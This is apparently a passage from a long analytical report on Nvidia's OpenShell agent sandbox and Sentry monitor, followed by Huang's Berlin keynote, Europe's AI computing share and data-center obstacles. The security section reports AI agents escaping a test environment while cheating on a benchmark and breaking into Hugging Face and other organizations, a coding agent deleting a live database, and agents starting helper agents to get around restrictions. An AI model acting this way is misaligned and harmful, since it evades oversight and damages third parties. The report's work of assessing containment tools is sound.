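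The design helps Nvidia sell hardware. Anyone can use OpenShell for free, but the recommended version replaces Intel's and AMD's processors with Nvidia's, and Sentry runs on Nvidia's own data processing unit. Coutand, who directs product marketing for Vera, told the interviewers in Gayton's article that Nvidia had set out to remove a bottleneck, not to build central processors. But the product line has kept growing, and in December Nvidia announced the Vera RTX PRO Server. Nvidia claimed that it runs certain tools up to 200 times as fast as servers with only x86 processors. Those tools use Nvidia's software for graphics processors, and the x86 servers in the comparison have no graphics processors.

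The case for a separate monitor would apply equally to another company's hardware, so Nvidia's commercial interest does not weaken it. Amazon has used its own Nitro cards to separate network and security functions from customers' machines since 2017. A company whose agents edit documents with few permissions may find OpenShell on its existing servers sufficient. A separate monitor is more useful to a company whose agents write and run code all day within reach of customer data. Such a company is also the most likely to benefit from faster processors.

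## Who has adopted OpenShell and what it leaves unsecured

The agent breakouts that prompted Nvidia to argue for a separate monitor also harmed outside organizations. According to Chan and D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Nvidia unveils security platform to stop AI agents from going rogue*, OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and OpenAI models breached an Australian health department's website. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their systems had also broken into other organizations. On 28 September 2026, Nvidia responded with the Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines OpenShell with the optional Sentry monitor. More than 100 organizations backed the platform.

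Justin Boitano, Nvidia's vice president of enterprise AI, told reporters that the platform "could have stopped the breach" at Hugging Face if AI labs had used it early in testing their models. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia launches safety platform to stop AI agents going rogue* (2026), the agent escaped its test environment while looking for a way to cheat on a benchmark and broke into accounts on four services. A sandbox with no route to those services should have prevented this, so Boitano's claim is plausible. But AI tests often need to download models or data, sometimes from Hugging Face itself, so the outcome would have depended largely on how narrow the rule for those downloads was. Nvidia does not appear to have rerun the incident with OpenShell in place. It also had an unusual interest in the case because it had agreed to buy Hugging Face.

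### From September to Berlin

Although Nvidia gave the Berlin architecture its own name, parts of it predate the announcement. By September, OpenShell was available as open-source software, and Nvidia's design already had it running on Vera processors, with Sentry on BlueField-4. In Berlin, Nvidia extended this design into a plan for a complete installation built around the Vera Rubin NVL72, which runs the models. It also named Canonical, SUSE and Red Hat as the suppliers of the Linux and Kubernetes systems that the architecture runs on. Some of that work had started by June, when Nvidia (2026) said that Canonical and Red Hat were integrating OpenShell and that Microsoft was helping to bring it to Windows.

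Gibson says Nvidia is also working with model makers to use OpenShell in research on advanced models. This may be the most important part of the announcement, since the agents that escaped were being tested by the companies that made them.

When Nvidia announced that the architecture was available immediately, the plan and the OpenShell software were available, but the Vera Rubin racks had at most begun to ship. Pogorelec reports that security companies were still adding support to their products.

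### Which companies use it

Nvidia's partners range from companies with a finished product to companies that have only agreed to cooperate. ServiceNow, whose software handles internal requests and approvals for large companies, seems to have gone furthest. On the day of Huang's speech, it announced the general release of Arc, a personal agent for long-running work, with OpenShell enforcing its limits, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达发布OpenShell参考架构，称可毫秒级阻止AI智能体越权* (2026). But six weeks later, Delgado wrote in Nvidia's *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access* (2026) that OpenShell "is coming to" the Arc desktop agent. The desktop version may be a later addition, or one of the descriptions may be imprecise.

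Other companies have connected OpenShell to existing products. Salesforce has integrated it with Slack, its workplace chat program, according to Mascellino (2026), in *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*. IBM has connected OpenShell to its Agent Identity service and to HashiCorp Vault, which stores passwords and keys, to verify an agent's identity and limit its access. In October, the business software company SAP was still integrating OpenShell with Joule Studio, its tool for building agents.

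Reports differ most on the role of the companies that make the leading models. ServerNews, citing Nvidia, lists Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Perplexity as users of the architecture. Gibson's article, which closely follows Nvidia's release, says only that businesses "can run agents from" Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others on it. A bank could run OpenAI's agents this way without OpenAI's involvement. 凤凰网 describes the model makers only as taking part in the collaboration. All three reports rely on Nvidia for their lists, and none shows that Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI uses OpenShell to contain its own agents.

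On 1 December, Nvidia named ten American organizations that had "adopted" OpenShell, including CrowdStrike, Databricks, EY, IBM, Palantir, Perplexity and ServiceNow. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were not among the ten. The list was a selection, but Nvidia would have had every reason to feature those companies. Nvidia also seems to use "adopted" loosely, since Delgado wrote the same day that OpenShell was still coming to Perplexity's Portable Computer.

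| Company | Reported use of OpenShell | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | Enforces limits on the Arc agent | Shipped, though the desktop version is unclear |
| Salesforce | Review and approval of agents' requests in Slack | Integration announced |
| IBM | Identity checks and limits on access | Integration announced |
| SAP | Joule Studio | Integration under way in October |
| Perplexity | Portable Computer | Planned as of December |
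| Microsoft | Support for OpenShell on Windows | Partner, supplying part of the system |
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Customers can run their agents on it | Partners |
| BBVA, Santander | Possible framework for agent safety | Exploring |

### A payment to the wrong supplier

Even a company that installs all of this correctly can lose money through an agent that never exceeds its permissions. Suppose a building firm has an agent that pays its suppliers. The policy lets the agent read invoices, look up suppliers in the accounting system and order payments through the firm's bank, which caps each payment at €20,000. An invoice for €18,400 arrives from Nordholz Elektro. The agent mistakenly opens the record of Nordholz Elektronik, a different company that the firm has used for years, and sends the payment there.

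OpenShell does not block the payment, because an approved program is contacting the bank's approved address to do something the policy allows. The supervisor inserts the credential and logs the request as permitted. The prover would not flag the policy either, because the firm does want its agent to pay suppliers. If the firm also runs Sentry, Sentry registers a payment of ordinary size to a familiar company.

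A tighter limit would reduce the possible loss without preventing the mistake. If the agent makes 50 payments a day, a cap of €20,000 on each still puts up to €1 million a day at risk, so the firm might want a daily cap as well. To prevent the mistake, the firm has to compare the supplier number and amount with the original order. That check belongs in the accounting system, which has the orders. Many firms already check human clerks' payments this way, and they would be unwise to drop the check because a sandboxed agent now makes the payments.

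The building firm can at least ask for its money back. TechSpot also mentions a coding agent that wiped a startup's live database and its backups in nine seconds. A policy against deleting data could have prevented this, but some agents need to delete data for their normal work.

Nvidia says one of the September platform's five principles is that AI labs, hardware makers and the businesses that use agents share responsibility. In the Hamburg case, most of that responsibility would fall on the building firm, since only the firm knows which supplier it owes.

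### Broad policies and hasty approvals

Nvidia advises operators to limit the policy to the permissions needed for "the declared task". But an instruction to pay this month's invoices doesn't specify which suppliers will send one, so the agent gets access to all of them. Mascellino cites guidance in which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that agents can have broad access to systems and data, and that their speed can make unexpected behavior harder to detect.

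Strict policies can also cause problems. Nvidia calls an agent's departure from its original instructions "agent drift". Abinaya (2026), in *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform With 100 Industry Partners*, lists policy restrictions among the causes, along with ambiguous prompts, bugs and missing tools. An agent that can't do a job in the expected way may look for another way that the policy permits. In Hamburg, if the right supplier's record were locked, the agent might choose the supplier with the similar name because that record was open. According to TechSpot, Nvidia says its tools use mathematical methods to detect one kind of workaround, in which an agent starts helper agents to get around a restriction.

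Another of Nvidia's principles is to give an agent more authority as its reasoning becomes more visible. This could help with the payment, because a reviewer might notice that the agent had chosen the supplier by name alone, but only if they read the reasoning before the payment went through.

Human approval has the same weakness. Salesforce's integration lets people review an agent's activity and approve or reject its requests for more access in Slack, which is convenient but makes it easy to approve a request between two chat messages without reading it. If an employee received 40 requests a day and one in 500 was harmful, she would see a harmful one every 12 or 13 working days on average, after hundreds that were fine. By then, many people would be clicking "approve" out of habit. A careless approval can have lasting effects because OpenShell adds a rule to the policy, and that rule may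 allow many later requests. Reducing the number of requests would probably help more than reminding employees to be careful.

### Outside assessments

Earlence Fernandes, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, called the September platform a "step in the right direction" in an email to the Associated Press. He wants more work on protections around the model, but said that traditional security methods leave several problems unsolved. As an example, he asked, "what is a good security policy to configure the system with?" Organizations that use Nvidia's prover still have to choose that policy themselves.

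Fernandes commented on the approach and did not report testing the software. Press coverage of the September and October launches mentions no independent test of how well OpenShell contains an agent. Nvidia's October announcement included figures for throughput, processor speed and the number of agents a system can support. These figures do not measure safety, and 凤凰网 points out that Nvidia did not give full baselines or test conditions for them.

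A useful test would put a capable agent under a policy written by an ordinary administrator and give the agent a reason to exceed its limits. The testers would count escapes, harmful actions that the policy allowed, and legitimate work that it blocked. Blocked work matters because administrators tend to loosen rules that keep interrupting people.

### Whether a shared safety layer helps

Nvidia argues for a shared layer by pointing to the history of the web, where it says encrypted connections and browser tabs made online shopping possible and this security sped up innovation. OpenShell could do something similar for the companies, probably many, that would otherwise give an agent an employee's password without other safeguards. Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia built the AI factory*, observes that everyone in the AI boom agrees that security matters, but few have put it first. With shared open-source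 code, a company without security specialists also benefits when someone else finds and fixes a flaw.

Isolating web pages in browsers did not end online fraud, because a shopper can still type her card number into a fake shop's website. The browser is working as intended when that happens, as OpenShell is when it lets the building firm's payment through.

A more serious objection is that the software may encourage companies to deploy agents before anyone has shown that they are safe. Huang says businesses are preparing to deploy "billions of AI agents". According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia debuts system designed to stop AI agents from going awry* (2026), he regards safety as an engineering challenge and offers the platform as a way to develop AI safely without slowing progress. Nvidia also sells the processors that those agents would need. If OpenShell prevented 90% of the harmful incidents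 each agent would otherwise cause, ten times as many agents would still cause the same total number of incidents. Nobody has measured the real percentage, and it is probably much lower for mistakes that agents make within their permissions.

The case for OpenShell is stronger than this objection for companies that already run agents with weaker controls. The breaches at Hugging Face and elsewhere show that developers were already giving agents dangerous capabilities without Nvidia's software. The objection is stronger when a company would otherwise have withheld those capabilities. Mascellino reports that energy and robotics organizations are working with the platform, including for systems that act in the physical world, where mistakes can be impossible to reverse.

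OpenShell alone raises less concern about dependence on Nvidia than the full architecture does. Developers can extend the software to Arm and Intel processors, but a company that builds its monitoring around Sentry would have to replace that monitoring if it changed hardware suppliers. The Decoder wrote in March that the Nemotron Coalition, Nvidia's alliance for developing open models, similarly tied model builders more closely to Nvidia's infrastructure. Even though OpenShell's code is open, if most companies used it, one serious flaw could expose them all at once, including those that had never bought anything from Nvidia.

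## Huang's case for building faster in Europe

Berlin was the last stop on Huang's tour, after London, Paris, Stockholm and Dublin. In the keynote, he told Europeans who want to be part of the AI economy that "you don't want to just be consuming the AI." He said they should also produce it and that "we could do all of that here in Europe," according to the Reuters story on KSL.

Most of the gloomier language in the coverage came from people other than Huang. The AP's reporter called Europe's AI industry "lagging" and gave the figure for its small share of the world's computing. Reuters' reporters wrote that the United States and Asia often leave Europe behind. Jeannette zu Fürstenberg of General Catalyst, an investor in AI companies, said before the speech that "the big bottleneck is compute," according to ABC News.

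### The argument and its weak points

Huang starts with a prediction, "Every company in Europe will become an AI company." If he is right, a region that only buys AI pays others for something all its businesses need and depends on them to keep supplying it. The argument about dependence is part of what Nvidia calls sovereign AI, the idea that each country should build and control its own data centers, data and models. *I am giving you money!* (Basu, 2026) describes this idea as central to Huang's global strategy.

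Huang said no other region has devoted itself so fully to precise mechanical and electronic systems. He sees the resulting skills and data as a foundation for physical AI, which operates robots and other machines, according to trend.at's *Nvidia investiert 10 Milliarden in Europa* (2026). If Europe has the engineers, factories and data, the main thing it lacks is computing capacity, which it should build now.

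Huang's argument is weakest where it moves from buying AI to losing income, because "producing" AI can mean making chips, training models or running data centers. If a Bavarian machine maker uses an American model that runs on Nvidia racks in Frankfurt, Germany gains construction work, electricity sales and some taxes, but the model's developer and Nvidia earn much of the money. In August 2025 Huang told investors that a gigawatt of AI data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. Most European companies prospered using computers with imported chips, and the machine maker may likewise gain just as much from a model running in Virginia.

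Nvidia's own product improvements also weaken the case for building immediately. cloudmagazin (2026) reports that a Rubin processor has five times the performance of its predecessor, Blackwell, for running models. A company that waits a year may get far more computing for its money, though it gives up a year of income and experience. Waiting makes less sense for a company that already has paying customers than for one that hopes to find them.

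Two days before the keynote, Huang also urged the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, to loosen regulation, saying, "There's nothing to regulate if the industry doesn't thrive." That is not quite true, since European rules also apply to American AI products sold in Europe. A region that imports all its AI may even have more reason to regulate it, because it has fewer other ways to influence the suppliers.

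### Europe's share of AI computing

The AP reports that Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States has 75%. It does not name its source, and EconoTimes cites the AP for both figures. The figures closely match a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers that the research group Epoch AI published in 2025, in which the United States had about 75% of the total performance and China about 15%. Researchers at the US Federal Reserve later used Epoch's data to estimate the European Union's share at 4.8%.

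If the AP's figures come from this dataset, they describe the first half of 2025, more than a year before Huang spoke. Epoch counted large clusters of AI chips by country, relying heavily on public information. It estimates that it captured only 10% to 20% of the world total, so the shares could be quite inaccurate if companies disclose more in one region than another. Europe also includes countries outside the European Union, such as Britain, Norway and Iceland.

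The International Energy Agency measures the electricity used by data centers of every kind. It attributed about 45% of the world total in 2024 to the United States and 15% to Europe, a ratio of three to one, compared with 15 to one for AI computing. This suggests that Europe has a large data center industry, but relatively little of it is the dense, specialized kind that Nvidia sells.

Catching up would take an enormous amount of building. The European Union produces roughly a sixth of the world's economic output, so a sixth of AI computing is a natural target. If the world has 100 units of computing, of which Europe has 5, Europe needs *E* units such that

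*E* ÷ (*E* + 95) = 1/6,

which gives *E* = 19, almost four times the present amount. That assumes everyone else stops building. If the rest of the world doubles its capacity in the meantime, Europe needs 38 units, or 7.6 times as much as it has.

Americans can buy the DSX POD too, so installing it within the 14-day target would raise Europe's share only if slow installation has held Europeans back more than Americans.

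A low share also doesn't prove that European developers lack computing, because they can rent it abroad. A developer in Berlin can easily train a model in Virginia unless the data has to stay in Europe. Zu Fürstenberg's remark is some evidence of a shortage, since her firm knows many European developers, although the firm would also benefit if they got cheaper computing.

### What became of the 2025 promises

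Huang had made much the same case in Paris in June 2025. Caulfield summed up the message in a post on Nvidia's blog, *NVIDIA CEO Drops the Blueprint for Europe's AI Boom*, writing that Europe "isn't just adopting AI — it's building it". Nvidia supported this with three large numbers.

Nvidia's *GTC Paris 2025 Keynote* (2025) includes a slide that attributes 20 AI factories to the European Union and names 13 computing centers. The other seven, two AI factories and five much larger "gigafactories", had no location yet. Nvidia hoped to supply this public program. The EU had selected 19 ordinary AI factories by October 2025, four more than the slide listed, but selection comes well before operation. Some build on existing computers. JUPITER, the container-based supercomputer at Jülich, belongs to one of the 13 centers and uses Nvidia chips. The Finnish center, CSC, runs LUMI, which uses AMD graphics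 processors.

Nvidia (2025) also promised more than 3,000 exaflops of Blackwell computing through European providers. One exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. The 3,000 figure is not directly comparable with JUPITER's rating of about one exaflop, which uses the precise 64-bit numbers that scientists need. According to a note in the Paris slides, Nvidia rates Blackwell with 4-bit numbers, which are far less exact and much faster to process. The same slides project a tenfold increase in Europe's AI computing from 2024 to 2026, apparently with little more than three times as many chips. Part of the difference comes from rating the older chips with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers.

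The promised 3,000 exaflops would take 300,000 Blackwell processors at 10 petaflops each, a speed implied by cloudmagazin's figure of 50 petaflops for a Rubin processor. Nvidia sometimes advertises Blackwell at twice that speed by assuming that the chip can skip some of the calculations, and then 150,000 would be enough.

The projects for which Nvidia gave numbers fall well short of either total. The French developer Mistral AI was to install 18,000 Grace Blackwell systems in a first phase. If each system has the usual two graphics processors and one central processor, that is 36,000 graphics processors. Nebius and Nscale planned 14,000 in Britain, and the industrial cloud in Germany was to have 10,000. Even if Mistral's systems count as 36,000 processors and the promised total is 150,000, these projects add up to 60,000, or 40%. The rest was to come from later phases and from projects without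 published numbers, such as Domyn's supercomputer in Italy.

Nvidia gave no deadline for the 3,000 exaflops, and no one appears to have published a count of how much is running. The figure would be much easier to reach today, because about 830 Vera Rubin racks, at 3.6 exaflops each, would be enough. They would fill about 120 DSX PODs and need around 200 megawatts, less than many single sites planned in the United States would need.

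The industrial cloud is the promise with the clearest result. Nvidia (2025) announced it as a data center with 10,000 graphics processors for European manufacturers, and Deutsche Telekom, Germany's largest telecoms company, opened it in Munich in February 2026. cloudmagazin, citing the company, reports that the data center increased Germany's AI computing capacity by 50%.

| Promise in June 2025 | Named processors | What is known by late 2026 |
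|---|---|---|
| 20 AI factories in the EU | None on the slide | 19 ordinary sites selected, at different stages |
| Over 3,000 exaflops | At most 60,000 of at least 150,000 | No published total |
| Industrial cloud in Germany | 10,000 | Open in Munich since February 2026 |

The project opened eight months after it was announced, which weakens the idea that Europe can't build quickly without containers. But it was small. If 10,000 processors increased Germany's capacity by half, the country previously had the equivalent of only 20,000. (JUPITER alone has about 24,000 older chips, so Deutsche Telekom presumably adjusted for performance or left out research computers.) The new total of 30,000 is about what one 100-megawatt site of DSX PODs would hold, and xAI's first installation in Memphis was more than three times as large.

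Munich was always meant as a first step. Hacker, in *NVIDIA and Deutsche Telekom Partner to Advance Germany's Sovereign AI*, calls it a "speedboat" toward the gigafactories, a program with 100,000 processors due to go online in 2027. He also cites a Deloitte forecast that German demand for data center capacity will triple to 5 gigawatts within five years. If that is right, operators should have more trouble getting computers than finding customers, although the forecast covers data centers of every kind.

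### Where Nvidia's $10 billion goes

Huang said in Berlin that Nvidia had invested nearly $10 billion in Europe over the past year. KSL instead reports that the company has "committed" that amount, and a company can spread a commitment over several years or attach conditions to it. According to Tsai, the total includes another $2 billion announced shortly before the conference.

Huang also mentioned stakes in 14 startups, announced in the previous week alone. trend.at's summary mistakenly assigns all $10 billion to these 14 companies. Basu counts four of the startups in France and five in Britain. *Germany signs AI partnership with Nvidia at Berlin investment summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) names four in Germany, which leaves one elsewhere. Nvidia does not appear to have published a full list of recipients with amounts.

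The larger sums probably went to established companies. Nvidia agreed to buy $1 billion of shares in the Finnish network equipment maker Nokia in October 2025 and $2 billion in Nebius, which is based in Amsterdam, in March 2026. If both count toward the total, they make up nearly a third of it. The table shows how some European companies in Nvidia's portfolio, including older investments, are connected to its products.

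| Company | Business | Connection to Nvidia's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Nebius, Nscale | Renting out AI computing | Buy Nvidia processors in large numbers |
| Mistral AI | AI models | Planned 18,000 systems in its first phase |
| Neura Robotics | Robots | Uses the Munich data center for training |
| Agile Robots | Robots | Developed a humanoid robot with Nvidia |
| Reflex Aerospace | Satellites | No purchase announced |

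Some of the money therefore returns to Nvidia. If Nvidia invests $100 million in a cloud company, for example, the company might spend $60 million of that on Nvidia processors. At a gross margin of about 75%, those processors cost Nvidia about $15 million to make, so the net cost of its $100 million stake is about $55 million. Basu reports that investors are questioning this circular flow because it makes it hard to tell how much demand would exist without Nvidia's help.

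Nvidia's investments in Europe are too small to add much to its present sales. Its revenue was about $216 billion in the year to January 2026, so even if all $10 billion came back as orders, the orders would be less than 5% of that. The investments make more sense as a way to develop future customers. According to Basu, shares and bonds of several companies that borrow heavily to buy Nvidia's chips had plunged by October, and governments could replace some of their demand.

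Robotics fits this pattern. Agile Robots plans to build 1,000 to 2,000 small humanoids in 2027, and Nvidia has an early lead in processors and software for such machines. The duck-shaped robots that Huang presented as a sign of European creativity came from Pollen Robotics, a French company owned by Hugging Face, which Nvidia has agreed to buy. The robots also did not follow his instructions. Liang (2026), in *Nvidia's Berlin keynote highlights AI scaling challenges in Europe*, saw limits in their movement and their understanding of instructions, so precise mechanics alone will not secure Europe's lead in physical AI.

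Nvidia gives similar advice elsewhere. Basu lists Saudi Arabia, South Korea, India, Malaysia and Africa among the places where Nvidia is helping to build national AI systems. These places can't all gain share of the world's computing from one another. If every country, including the United States, doubled its capacity, their shares would stay the same, and Nvidia would sell a great deal of equipment. Each country would still have more computing for its own use, which is a better reason to build than its ranking.

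### How Europeans responded

Germany's government responded warmly but made few commitments on data centers. On 19 October its economy and research ministries signed a declaration of intent with Nvidia to develop AI models for industry, according to EconoTimes' *German Ministries Sign NVIDIA Declaration to Develop Industrial AI Models* (2026). n-tv's *Bund kooperiert mit Nvidia bei Entwicklung von KI-Robotik* (2026) reports that the models are for robots and industrial plants. A declaration of intent does not normally oblige anyone to buy anything, and Stanciuc reports that the economy ministry gave no further details.

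Merz put more weight on data than on computing. He asked the Mittelstand, Germany's small and medium-sized companies, to "open your doors for AI to make use of your data". EconoTimes' *Merz Seeks Annual AI Talks With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), citing Nvidia's account, reports that Huang told him this industrial knowledge "belongs to you" and that AI would only add to it. Merz also wants to meet Huang at least once a year to review Germany's progress. If Merz is right that Germany's main advantage is unused company data, persuading thousands of firms to share it could take longer than building the data centers.

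In France, President Emmanuel Macron received Huang, and the economy minister compared the AI revolution to the Gold Rush. Italy's industry minister, Adolfo Urso, had already adopted the argument about control in 2025, when he called an agreement involving Nvidia and Domyn a step toward "technological sovereignty".

Large companies were also supportive. Siemens agreed to work with Nvidia on AI-operated factories, and Mercedes-Benz chief executive Ola Källenius told the Berlin audience that autonomous driving could eliminate deaths caused by human error. Made for Germany, an initiative of around 150 companies and investors that Siemens and Deutsche Bank helped establish, estimates that up to €4.1 trillion could be invested in Germany by 2035. That figure includes energy and defense as well as AI, and it is not a commitment.

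The critics were fewer and had less time on stage. Basu warns that countries seeking independence in AI may come to rely more than ever on one American company. This is a fair concern about equipment, but a government that moves its work from an American cloud company to a domestic one gains some control even if both use Nvidia's chips.

Protesters interrupted the keynote, using a banner to tell Huang to "clean up" his business. Liang identifies them as Greenpeace. The broadcast did not pick up their demands clearly, according to trend.at. Huang asked the guards not to handle the protesters roughly and promised to talk to them later.

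## What holds up data centers in Europe

A DSX POD needs a prepared site, and in Europe getting an electricity supply is usually the slowest part of preparing one. Prices, permits, money and a lack of customers can also hold a project back, though not equally in every country.

### Waiting for the grid

A new data center in Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Paris or Dublin waits 7 to 10 years for a grid connection, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026). In newer markets such as Italy and Spain, the wait is 3 to 5 years. Congestion has delayed some projects by up to 13 years.

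*Europe is hungry for AI data centres* (Hajdari, 2026) also gives 7 to 10 years, citing a study by the think tank Interface, but the two figures may not be independent. Published wait times can also rest on thin evidence. Those in *Grids for data centres*, by the energy think tank Ember, come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), local reports and an article by AVK-SEG, which sells power equipment to data centers and benefits if customers expect long queues.

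Data centers used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2025. To avoid overloading the network, the grid operator stopped accepting new ones around Dublin, which Ember describes as a de facto moratorium until 2028. The European Commission reports that this stalled €8 billion to €10 billion of planned investment. In December 2025 Ireland's energy regulator, the CRU, opened a route for new data centers to connect if they bring generation or storage to match their demand and cover most of their yearly consumption with new Irish renewable power. A developer with 54 containers would therefore also need about 100 megawatts of generators or batteries.

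New grid connections in Frankfurt are effectively impossible until at least 2030, according to Interface. Some of the power counted as taken, there and elsewhere, is not being used, because large cloud companies buy land and reserve power without building on the site.

Developers can try to avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power, usually with gas turbines, but they then have to wait for the turbines. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, lists turbines and transformers among the bottlenecks that take years to clear. A quicker way is to reuse an industrial site that already has a grid connection. The Commission warns that such connections can be too small for large data centers, but many would be large enough for a container that needs about 1.84 megawatts.

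### Prices and the pull of the north

Europe's electricity is expensive on average, but prices vary widely between countries. The table is based on the Commission's industrial prices for 2025 and assumes that one container runs at 1.84 megawatts all year, which uses 16.1 million kilowatt-hours.

| Place | Price per kWh | Yearly bill for one container |
|---|---|---|
| United States | €0.090 | €1.5 million |
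| Finland | €0.101 | €1.6 million |
| Sweden | €0.121 | €2.0 million |
| EU average | €0.190 | €3.1 million |
| Germany | €0.275 | €4.4 million |
| Ireland | €0.296 | €4.8 million |

The European prices are for medium-sized customers that use at most 2 million kilowatt-hours a year. One container uses eight times that, and large customers generally pay less, so the table probably overstates Germany's disadvantage against the United States. The comparison between Germany and Finland is more reliable because both prices come from the same statistics.

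Moving a container from Germany to Finland would save €2.8 million (about $3.2 million) a year in electricity. At Huang's lower figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, the container and its share of the site cost about $92 million, or $18.4 million a year over five years. Electricity adds about $5.1 million a year in Germany and $1.9 million in Finland, so the move cuts the total annual cost by about 14%. That saving can determine where a company builds, but a company that already has power in Frankfurt may well earn more by starting there now.

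Interface also reports that OpenAI paused investments in Britain and Norway because of high electricity prices. Price may not have been the only reason in Norway, since the north of the country has some of Europe's cheapest power.

New capacity is increasingly going to the Nordic countries, Spain, Poland and other newer markets, according to Rabobank (2026). But the IEA found that most announced projects are still planned for the old hubs, where the network cables and business customers are. That proximity matters less for AI than for many other services. A signal takes 10 to 15 milliseconds to get from Poland to Frankfurt and back, a delay that matters for a payment system but hardly at all for an agent that works on a task for an hour. Training a model doesn't require users nearby either.

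### Permits and neighbors

A developer may need separate approvals for zoning, construction, environmental effects and the grid connection, often from authorities that do not coordinate. Bulgaria's zoning rules have no suitable category for data centers. In Ireland, Apple gave up an €850 million project in Athenry in 2018 after years of planning delays and appeals.

Some governments have simplified the process. Germany lets developers apply for several permits at the same time, France designates sites in advance, and Finland encourages developers to build in existing industrial areas. The Commission worries that these national fixes make the rules differ even more between countries. Such differences inconvenience companies expanding across Europe but hardly affect a developer with one site.

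Public opposition could become a bigger obstacle than paperwork. *Ireland is Helping Shape a Data Center Boom* (Wade, 2026) reports that thousands of people marched in Dublin in early November 2026 to demand a moratorium on large new data centers, and that there were also protests in Helsinki, Amsterdam, Paris and Zaragoza. In the United States, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. AI Policy Bulletin (2026) cites this figure in presenting Salvatore d'Ambrosio's argument that European towns should get a say, a share of the benefits and commitments they can enforce. Using containers may not reduce local opposition, since a field of them with outdoor fans looks no better than a hall and could be louder.

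### Money and customers

The EU wants to at least triple its data center capacity within five to seven years. Jones Day's *EU Data Center Rules Combine Expansion Incentives with New Energy Obligations* (2026) puts the necessary investment at about €200 billion, most of it private.

That €200 billion looks too small if much of the new capacity is for AI. Tripling the EU's 2025 capacity of about 12.4 gigawatts means adding 24.8 gigawatts, so the sum works out to about €8.1 million per megawatt. According to ThinkSet, a consultancy's magazine, construction in the main hubs costs €8.7 million to €13.4 million per megawatt, excluding computers. If a quarter of the new capacity were AI data centers at Huang's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, that quarter would cost $310 billion.

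European companies have trouble raising the money to build data centers. Google spent $9.6 billion on data centers worldwide in one quarter of 2025, while the French cloud company OVHcloud's capital spending was €361 million for its whole financial year. Lenders also consider whether a project has its permits and grid connection, so a developer still waiting for these may be unable to borrow. Faster installation would shorten the time a borrower pays interest on idle machines, but it wouldn't help a developer get the loan.

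The Commission estimates that the EU is short of almost 3 gigawatts. Only 7.4% of the space in Europe's main markets is vacant, a record low, and asking prices for small leases have risen 51% since 2022. Yet Interface found facilities running at half capacity. Low vacancy and low use can coexist because vacancy measures only unrented space, and a tenant can rent space and power long before using them.

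The shortage covers data centers of every kind, not only those built for AI. According to the latest figure in the Commission's report, only 13.5% of EU businesses use AI. The Commission expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to account for 65% of European data center demand by 2028. A new operator hoping to sell AI computing to ordinary European companies is therefore taking more risk than the low vacancy rate suggests.

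### What a 14-day installation changes

Suppose the grid connection, the preparation of the site and the factory work all start on the same day and run in parallel. If they take *G*, *S* and *F* months, and installation takes another *I*, the whole project takes

*T* = max(*G*, *S*, *F*) + *I*.

The DSX POD cuts *I* from six months to 14 days, or about half a month, if Nvidia meets its target. The table shows the effect on three projects. The first two use the shortest waits in the Commission's ranges, seven years for an old hub and three for a newer market. The site and factory times are assumptions. In the conventional build, *F* stands for the delivery of ordinary racks.

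| Project | *G* | *S* | *F* | Conventional | DSX POD | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, new connection | 84 | 18 | 12 | 90 months | 84.5 months | 6% |
| Spain, new connection | 36 | 18 | 12 | 42 months | 36.5 months | 13% |
| Old factory with enough power | 0 | 8 | 8 | 14 months | 8.5 months | 39% |

The saving is 5.5 months each time, but in Frankfurt it comes at the end of a seven-year wait for power. It may even disappear, because an operator who knows when the power will arrive can install ordinary racks during the last six months of the wait, using a temporary supply for testing, and open at about the same time. The container's buyer can still order the processors a few months later and perhaps get newer ones.

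Nothing else would delay opening at the old factory, so the operator could open there 5.5 months earlier if the container arrives on time.

Sites that already have power therefore benefit most. They include closed factories, former power stations and data centers whose tenants have contracted for more electricity than they use. A ministry or hospital that needs only one or two containers also has a better chance of finding a suitable connection. A new 300-megawatt campus near Frankfurt benefits least. An operator there with an existing connection might gain more from power-saving software, which can raise output without a new cable.

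### What the EU is doing

The EU has two main programs, one to pay for very large AI data centers and one to make data centers of all kinds easier to build. Neither has added any capacity yet.

On 30 July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) describes a €30 billion plan in which the EU and its member states pay €10 billion and private investors pay the rest. Only about €1 billion had been committed by then, so *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (Associated Press, 2026) makes the offer sound firmer than it was.

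The budget also looks low for the number of chips. Split among seven sites, €30 billion comes to about €4.3 billion ($4.9 billion) each. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports a similar official estimate of at least €4 billion to €5 billion per site. At Huang's prices, $4.9 billion buys 80 to 100 megawatts, enough for 22,000 to 27,000 Rubin processors in DSX PODs. Bidders could choose cheaper chips, add more over time or raise more private money, but seven sites of the promised size will probably cost far more than €30 billion.

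The program is running late. The EU adopted the legal basis, Regulation 2026/150, at the beginning of the year and took another six months to open the bidding. German planners had hoped for a gigafactory in 2027. The target is now mid-2028, according to the Romanian report *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație* (Stan, 2026). That is two years after bidding opened, but a new grid connection takes at least three. Realistically, the winners will be bidders with sites that already have power, where factory-built containers could help.

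The second program is the Cloud and AI Development Act. The European Commission planned to propose it in late 2025 or early 2026, according to its *Call for Evidence for an Impact Assessment* (2025), but did not do so until 3 June 2026. It was still a proposal when the European Parliamentary Research Service updated its *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) on 18 November. The Parliament and the member states have to agree on a text before it becomes law.

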